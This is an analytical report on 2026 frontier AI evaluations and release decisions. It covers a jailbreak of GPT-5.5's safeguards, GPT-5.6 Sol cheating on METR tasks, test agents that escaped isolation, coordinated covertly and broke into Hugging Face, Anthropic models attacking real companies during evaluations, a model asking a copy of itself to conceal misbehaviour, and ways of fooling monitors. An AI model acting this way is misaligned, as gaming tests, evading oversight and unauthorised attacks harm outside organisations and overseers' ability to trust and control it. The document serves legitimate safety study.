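METR's 16-hour figure is evidence that Mythos Preview can often finish a well-specified software job that would take a skilled newcomer about two working days. It doesn't mean that the model can run unsupervised for 16 hours or replace an employee who knows the code. The figure doesn't carry over to other kinds of work either. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If that ratio held for Mythos Preview, its horizon for visual computer use would be 10 to 24 minutes. The 16-hour figure is also weak evidence about hacking ability, the reason for the restricted release, because METR's score mixes cyber tasks with many others.

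### What partners' use revealed

A staged release is both a precaution and a test, because the small group that gets the model first uses it in conditions that a laboratory cannot easily copy. Glasswing's partners had their own software, staff who could tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and weeks of ordinary work in which to use the model.

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the false-alarm rate was lower than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

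Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of these. Of those checked, about 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the findings would be both real and serious, which assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

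The more surprising result was how few of the flaws had been repaired. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. By 7 June, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of all kinds. Part of the backlog was due to how recent the reports were, since the usual disclosure period is 90 days. No simulated attack could have measured the backlog, but it matters for deciding when to release a model, because a head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can install repairs before it ends.

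The partners' results are weaker evidence that the model was better than older ones at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of officially recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, and saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. An outsider could settle much of this by giving Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same code and the same budget.

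The partner trial also could not show whether safeguards would stop a determined attacker, because Anthropic chose partners it trusted and monitored their requests for misuse without blocking any. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model instead. The May update gave no figures for how often the model had exceeded its instructions on partners' systems, although a staged release is a good way to measure this.

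The partners bore the risk that the model would act recklessly on their own machines. They had agreed to this, and Anthropic had urged them not to use the model where such actions could do damage that was hard to reverse. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, did much of the work. Everyone who used the unrepaired software was exposed if an attacker found the same flaws, and most of those people had no say. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

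### From partners to the public

In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) described as its first Mythos-tier model for general use. Fable 5 diverted both biology and cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic offered selected partners the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

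A week is a short time to solve a problem that Anthropic had just called a major challenge. Anthropic may have first wanted safeguards precise enough to allow legitimate security work, then settled for diverting nearly all security requests to another model, which would make the two statements easier to reconcile. Diverting requests is easier to build, but ordinary users who want help securing their software lose the better model. That same month, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. By 6 October, Anthropic was offering approved security professionals three tiers of access with fewer blocks on cyber work, and was moving the Glasswing partners into one of them.

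### Caution or advertisement

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and some thought withholding the model was itself a form of advertising. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors how powerful the product is, and Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing.

Outside testing by AISI suggests that the danger was not mostly a sales pitch, since the model was the first to complete a 32-step attack. Tom Quinn, reporting on the April results for the news site DIGIT, wrote that the question was still unsettled and that the model struggled more with complex attacks than with isolated tasks. He was right that AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended systems. But the model surpassed older ones most clearly on the complex attack, even though it failed seven times in ten.

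Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, and estimated that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from AISI's simulated networks, a benchmark that Anthropic created, and two academic benchmarks whose development Anthropic supported. AISI's results are the most useful check on the company's claims because Anthropic had a role in the other three benchmarks, though that role does not make them wrong.

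The test results don't establish that a general release would have been a disaster. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Some of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. A few weeks without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about a rare event. Still, AISI's results are consistent with the possibility that a public release would have made attacks on neglected networks more common and changed little for well-defended ones.

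What the restriction cost Anthropic also helps to tell caution from marketing, since a gesture made for show should cost little. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales. It also promised the credits, but those probably cost it less than their face value, and some of the partners who received them were likely to become paying customers. After using the credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 was priced at $10 and $50, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The restriction therefore did cost Anthropic money, but less than the headline figure suggests.

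AISI can test whether a claim is true, but a company can still make a true claim for publicity. A written rule, dated before the tests, would be better evidence of the motive if it specified which result would stop a general release and which safeguards would permit one. Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction, so outsiders have no such rule to check its April and June decisions against.

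## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: what outside testers could not settle

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 for general use on 23 April 2026. Sixteen days earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had similar hacking skills, and kept it from the public. OpenAI relied on safeguards to prevent misuse, but AISI had found a way past them during testing and could not check whether the fix worked. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its score depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating.

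### The repair that AISI could not check

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection against hacking requests. OpenAI trains the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI reviews accounts that trigger these monitors and can ban them. Verified security professionals can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

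OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious requests. In six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. It worked on every request in the set, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. Anyone who found the method could have used the model's hacking capabilities, which OpenAI meant to reserve for vetted customers.

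OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to its card, AISI could not verify the final configuration because of a "configuration issue in the version provided". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the issue was in the deployed version. If so, the fault may have been in the product the public was using. OpenAI's account is first-hand, but OpenAI has more to lose if The Decoder is right.

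OpenAI had some evidence that the repair worked. It had hired other outside specialists to attack the safeguards, and OpenAI said the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak they found that it had verified. That statement does not mention any jailbreak found by AISI. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though he accepted that the updated safeguards might hold and that monitoring and account bans gave extra protection.

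Blocking known jailbreaks is a weaker achievement than being hard to jailbreak. To measure the second, someone has to attack the repaired system afresh and see how long a new method takes to find. Suppose, as a simplification, that experts find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, and let μ be the average number of hours until the next one. The chance of finding nothing in t hours is then

e^(−t/μ)

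If the repair did nothing and μ is still 6 hours, a six-hour retest would find nothing 37% of the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the repair worked. An 18-hour retest would find nothing only 5% of the time. If the repair raised μ to 60 hours, the 18-hour retest would find nothing about 74% of the time, so 18 hours of expert work would distinguish the two cases fairly well.

These numbers are rough, because a single success after six hours is consistent with a true average of anywhere from under 2 hours to over 200, and testers who already know one way in may find the next one faster. Still, such a retest would take one expert two or three working days. OpenAI could probably have waited for it, or launched with tighter limits on cyber requests until AISI had finished.

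### When the tested version is not the released one

If testers find a hole in a system's safeguards, the developer repairs it, and the test result then describes a version that nobody will use. The developer has to schedule a second test after the repairs, which usually come just before the launch date. Freezing the system before the first test does not solve this, because the test is meant to find things to change.

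The model can also change after testing. Between 2 and 9 April, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 (versions saved late in its development). They differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version. A slight difference could easily affect findings about refusals, because a small amount of further training can change what a model refuses to do. It is unlikely to affect broad findings, such as that the later checkpoint outscored human experts on tests of biological knowledge.

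AISI's published scores for GPT-5.5 also rose after the release, so people who read OpenAI's card on launch day saw the lowest figures. The card reported one success in ten attempts on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had completed. A week later AISI gave the figure as two in ten, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported, and AISI's May comparison had three in ten. The average success rate on expert-level hacking challenges rose from 66.7% in the card to 71.4% in AISI's own publication. These changes are all small enough to be chance, but extra attempts, a different checkpoint or a correction could also explain them.

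For GPT-5.6, OpenAI left more time for repairs by starting with a limited preview. OpenAI reports that it had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. OpenAI is still checking its own repairs, but this is better than making them just before a general release because outsiders could also check them during the preview.

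### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

As with Mythos Preview, METR estimates a 50% time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on timed tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was difficult to decide what counted as a success. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had tested using the same agent software.

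| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

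An invented example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model completes 90% of two-hour tasks honestly. On 16-hour tasks it completes 40% honestly, cheats on 35% and fails the other 25%. Fitting METR's type of curve to these two points gives:

| Cheating counts as | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90% | 40% | About 12 hours |
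| Discarded | 90% | 62% | About 28 hours |
| Success | 90% | 75% | 128 hours |

In the last row, the odds of success are 9 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 3 to 1 on 16-hour tasks, so they fall to a third when tasks become eight times longer. On METR's curve they fall to a third again with the next eightfold increase, reaching 1 to 1, the 50% point, at 16 × 8 = 128 hours, which is far longer than any task in the example. In the first row, the 50% point lies between the two groups of tasks. In the other two rows, the model succeeds more than half the time even on the longest tasks, so the estimate comes from extending the curve past all the data.

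None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts could overestimate the model, because it may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

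A better remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. Both fixes take time, and the next model may find other loopholes.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. The figures do not establish that Sol is less capable than Mythos Preview, because METR's intervals for the two models overlap for most of their length and the usual rule lowers the score of a model that cheats more. Later, in November, METR reviewed the skills that could speed up AI research and development (R&D) and said they were "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

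### What METR concluded anyway

METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI R&D or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

This is reasonable, because ruling out an enormous jump takes much less precision than measuring a time horizon. But the benchmark scores came from the developer, and the trend is only a basis for predicting how any new model will perform, so neither is an independent measurement of this one. OpenAI stated that no GPT-5.6 model reached even the lower High threshold for self-improvement, which it defines as matching a capable mid-career research engineer. METR drew a narrower conclusion and gave no view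 on whether the models reached that threshold.

METR had seen the model cheat, and OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had detected and reported it. That suggested OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

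This argument alone would make both good and bad behaviour hard to interpret. A developer can partly solve this problem by measuring how well its monitors work. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5. It took examples of misbehaviour that people had already labelled and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, so that each example was in effect new to the monitor. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least 2 out of 4 for severity, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. At the time, human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4, so a new kind of serious misbehaviour might have been flagged without anyone reading it. OpenAI was developing extra stages of monitoring to pass unusual low-rated cases to people.

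METR could not run such a check itself. It wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR also carries out company-wide risk assessments with that kind of access.

### Conditions that limit an outsider's claims

What outside testers can claim depends heavily on the terms of their access. These were the main published terms for AISI's work on GPT-5.5 and METR's on two later models:

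| | GPT-5.5, AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Claude Opus 5.5, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six hours to find the jailbreak; total not published | Not published | 10 business days |
| Access | A launch checkpoint and one with fewer refusals | The final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning | The model, through Anthropic's programming interface |
| Effort | Up to 100 million tokens per simulated attack | Time-horizon tasks, plus OpenAI's guide for setting up its Codex software | Five tasks, mostly difficult and long |
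| Publication | Summary in OpenAI's card, then AISI's own results | OpenAI reviewed and approved the report | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft |
| Payment | Publicly funded | None | None |

When a model refuses a task, testers cannot tell whether it is able to do it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off, but the model itself still refused often enough to limit what SecureBio could learn from one set of laboratory-style tasks. AISI avoided most of this problem in its hacking tests because it had a checkpoint that refused less often.

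Testers also need to see what a model writes while it works. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50% on a test, and it scored 99.6%. The score alone suggests that the model does not hide its abilities. But in 52% of those samples the model commented, at least moderately clearly, on being in an alignment test, and in some it named the test as one for sandbagging or deception. It made no such comments when the incentive was absent. Because of these comments, Apollo could not tell whether the model would have been as honest if it had believed the incentive was real.

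A larger token budget can also change a test result. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each hacking challenge and 100 million for each simulated attack, and the model's performance was still improving at those limits. Its scores are therefore a minimum for what an attacker who can pay for more tokens could get from the same model.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would look only for confidential information, and METR reports that it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had already disclosed the same review and approval terms in its November 2025 report on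 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR defended the arrangement as a step forward, because developers share more when they know that testers will not pass it on. Without the confidential benchmark scores, METR would have had little evidence about Sol after its own measurement failed. But readers may have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. This happened in a later review of Anthropic, where the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

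METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer can still decline to give access next time. METR lists 15 model evaluations and did only three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before its release.

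The Opus 5.5 evaluation shows how a narrow test can sound broader than it was. METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that METR and another firm, Frontier Design, had tested the model before release, then immediately praised the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment audit. Each statement may be accurate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that METR had vouched for the model's behaviour. Anthropic was more precise in the system card, where it cited external testing only to support its finding on AI R&D.

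### Whether developers' reports support their conclusions

Even if OpenAI's test results are accurate, they do not justify its conclusion that GPT-5.5 was below High for self-improvement. The model had a median score of 50.5% on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. On another test, of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day, the best of the three models compared scored 5.8%. To judge whether GPT-5.5 matches a mid-career engineer, readers need to know how such an engineer would score on the same problems, which the card's text does not report. OpenAI may well be right, since its managers know what their engineers can do, but outsiders cannot tell from the models' scores alone.

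Other parts of the same card are easier to check. OpenAI decided in advance to investigate further if the model's score on a set of biochemistry questions rose 30% over the previous model's. It rose by 1.35 percentage points, so readers can see that the model stayed below the threshold, even if they think 30% is too generous.

METR made a more serious criticism of Anthropic. In a report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a company that wants to show that its model is safe also needs a good argument for it.

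In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's July 2026 system card, Mowshowitz complained that models now score near the maximum on Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company was relying on "vibes". But once a test is too easy, the impressions of people who use the model every day may be better evidence than another perfect score, just as a few testers' unease about GPT-4o proved more useful than its good test results. Current tests also seldom require a model to remember a large project for weeks or to learn on the job, so a high score does not show that it could replace a researcher. A developer can therefore be right to set its threshold well above what the tests measure. It then needs other evidence that the model is below the threshold, and staff impressions are hard for outsiders to check and can easily be interpreted in the company's favour.

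Anthropic's September card for Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Such measures are firmer evidence than impressions and bear more directly on whether research is speeding up, but outsiders have to trust or inspect the company's internal data.

Some outside reviews have been favourable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. It found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though more analysis would help in some places. METR reached different verdicts on two Anthropic reports, which suggests that it was judging the arguments and not simply approving or opposing the company.

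The critical review also led to changes. METR (2026) published it in May with an updated version that took account of Anthropic's planned revisions, and promised another update if the final text affected its opinion. The review came out about three months after the date on the original report, too late to inform a decision about releasing the model. Anthropic had also agreed to the review, and a developer under more pressure could choose a more lenient reviewer or none at all.

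## The Hugging Face break-in: harm during testing, before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check at launch would not have covered it. METR had warned eighteen months earlier that models could do harm before release.

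### METR's argument and the best reply

Testing a product just before it goes on sale makes sense if the main danger is to the customer, as with a car or a toy. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR argued that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its weights as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse it in secret. Even during training, an AI agent may pursue a goal that nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. METR compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone uses the results.

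METR wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked them to secure the weights, monitor their own use of the model and disclose its dangerous capabilities.

The best reply is that most outsiders who would misuse a model cannot reach it until its release. Before then, its users are employees, and the company can identify them and log their work. After release, it may have hundreds of millions of users. METR accepted much of this. It credited pre-deployment testing with preventing harms such as cybercrime by customers, and called it probably necessary, though not enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much harm can happen before a release. METR described that danger in 2025 but did not cite a case of serious damage.

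### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The models ran with reduced safeguards, as is usual in capability tests. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these found an unapproved way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

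OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another independent research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at the company. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and the unreleased research model for most of the rest.

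The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the hidden answers, but they wrongly thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They most often joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, but the others continued.

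Hugging Face suffered the most. Agents ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI (2026) found that they had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, but agents took control of one of its research clusters. Hugging Face and the other outsiders had not agreed to take part in a test, unlike the companies that tried Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

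| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI has made repairs, which also erase the message board, and resumed testing; agents create a new board |
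| From 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the activity, discloses it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

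The observation in late May is more troubling than the late alert, because OpenAI then had about six weeks to prevent the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI agrees that some should have prompted an earlier response. Better tests would not have fixed this, since someone had already seen the problem.

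OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. OpenAI also found that agents compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. The outside investigators did not check either result, because their agreement excluded safeguards and planned repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the investigators to the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the warning in May.

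OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and locked away the research model's weights. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in training or tests. OpenAI attributed the tighter rules partly to the incident and partly to the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release.

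The incident supports METR's warning about agents, but it provides no evidence about theft or misuse by employees. It also complicates METR's advice to test earlier, because the harm came from the kind of test METR recommends, and if such a test is run sooner, the risks come sooner too.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of their isolation. The test instructions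 told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

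The rates are

3 incidents ÷ 141,006 runs ≈ 0.0021%, or 1 in 47,002

6 runs ÷ 141,006 runs ≈ 0.0043%, or 1 in 23,501

With only three incidents, the true rate per run could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Even so, a developer that runs enough tests should expect some harm. If the runs are independent and the rate is 1 in 47,002, the calculation used earlier for rare failures in replayed conversations gives:

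| Test runs | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 19% |
| 141,006 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 million | 21 | Over 99.9% |

The average rate also predicts the next test poorly, because it combines how often a dangerous situation arises with how the model behaves when it does. When Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If a contractor repeated the same mistake across a thousand similar tests, the developer could face hundreds of attacks.

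The first search had also missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This larger set included many tests unrelated to hacking, so a rate of four incidents in 481 million, or about 1 in 120 million, would be misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that the number of known incidents depends on who looks for them, and that almost nobody else publishes how many runs they checked.

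Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that Mythos 5 had been reckless. Anthropic had found it encouraging that the research model stopped once it recognised a real target. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

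Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, but it has since added one. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that monitoring its agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm in time.

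All four incidents happened in tests built by the same contractor, which The Next Web treats as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. But using a different tester does not remove the danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate case, reported by AISI on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own testing. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

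### Assessing a company instead of a launch

METR has since tried assessing whole companies at regular intervals, including models that only their staff can use. Its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they stood in February and March. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

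Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reviewed the work, describes it as a study of means, motive and opportunity. Testing a model by itself misses opportunity, which depends on what the company lets its agents do and how closely it watches them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence and findings:

| Question | Main evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| What could agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of internal use | They finished software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
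| Would they attempt harm? | Past incidents, cheating in METR's own tasks and information about training | They routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish hard tasks; METR knew of none taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Could they succeed? | Information about monitoring, and a three-week exercise inside Anthropic | Monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied |

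In the exercise at Anthropic, a METR researcher played a malicious model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

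The Hugging Face incident fits this picture fairly well. The agents were trying to pass a test, not gain long-term power, and OpenAI traced the attack to them within about a day of the alert. But when OpenAI dealt with the outage in early July, it did not understand what the message board meant, and testing resumed. METR's point about active investigations is therefore less reassuring if investigators don't know what to look for. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list that began with the May report, includes 25 cases that involve both overreach and deception. METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list if companies had used it. OpenAI did not use its reasoning monitors on the ExploitGym runs.

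The method focuses on agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company, according to METR's thread, which Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reposts. That focus excludes misuse by customers, as well as theft of the weights and misuse by employees, which were both part of METR's argument in 2025. Companies take part voluntarily and approve which of their non-public evidence METR may publish. In the first round, METR tested only Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, although METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October.

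Periodic assessments can also miss what happens between rounds. METR planned to repeat the assessment about every six months and dates the second round from August to October 2026. OpenAI trained the model behind the Hugging Face attack in May and June, and the attack came in July, so both the training and the attack fell between the two rounds. Periodic assessment can show that a company's monitoring is weak before a model exploits it, but someone still has to watch each new model between rounds. It also can't show whether a chatbot will help a customer build a weapon, so developers still need to test for that before release.

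### When to start, and how to contain the test

Testing before widespread internal use, which is METR's minimum, would have been too late here because OpenAI's agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training. Monitoring needs to begin when a model in training first gets tools. Tests for dangerous skills need to be repeated as the model improves, because one early test is not enough, as Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview showed.

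The earlier calculation of a test's value subtracted c for testing and delay, but nothing for harm to outsiders. It valued the better test at 12.5, on a scale where releasing a sound model was worth 100. If that test takes 10,000 runs and incidents occur at the rate in Anthropic's first review, the expected number of incidents is 0.21. If each incident does 20 units of harm to outsiders, the test's value falls to about 8.2. If each does 100, the value falls to about −8.8, and the test is no longer worth running. At that level of harm, cutting the incident rate to a tenth would raise the value to about 10.4. The harm figures are invented, but the example shows that containment can determine whether a test is worth running, and that a developer which ignores harm to outsiders will spend too little on containment.

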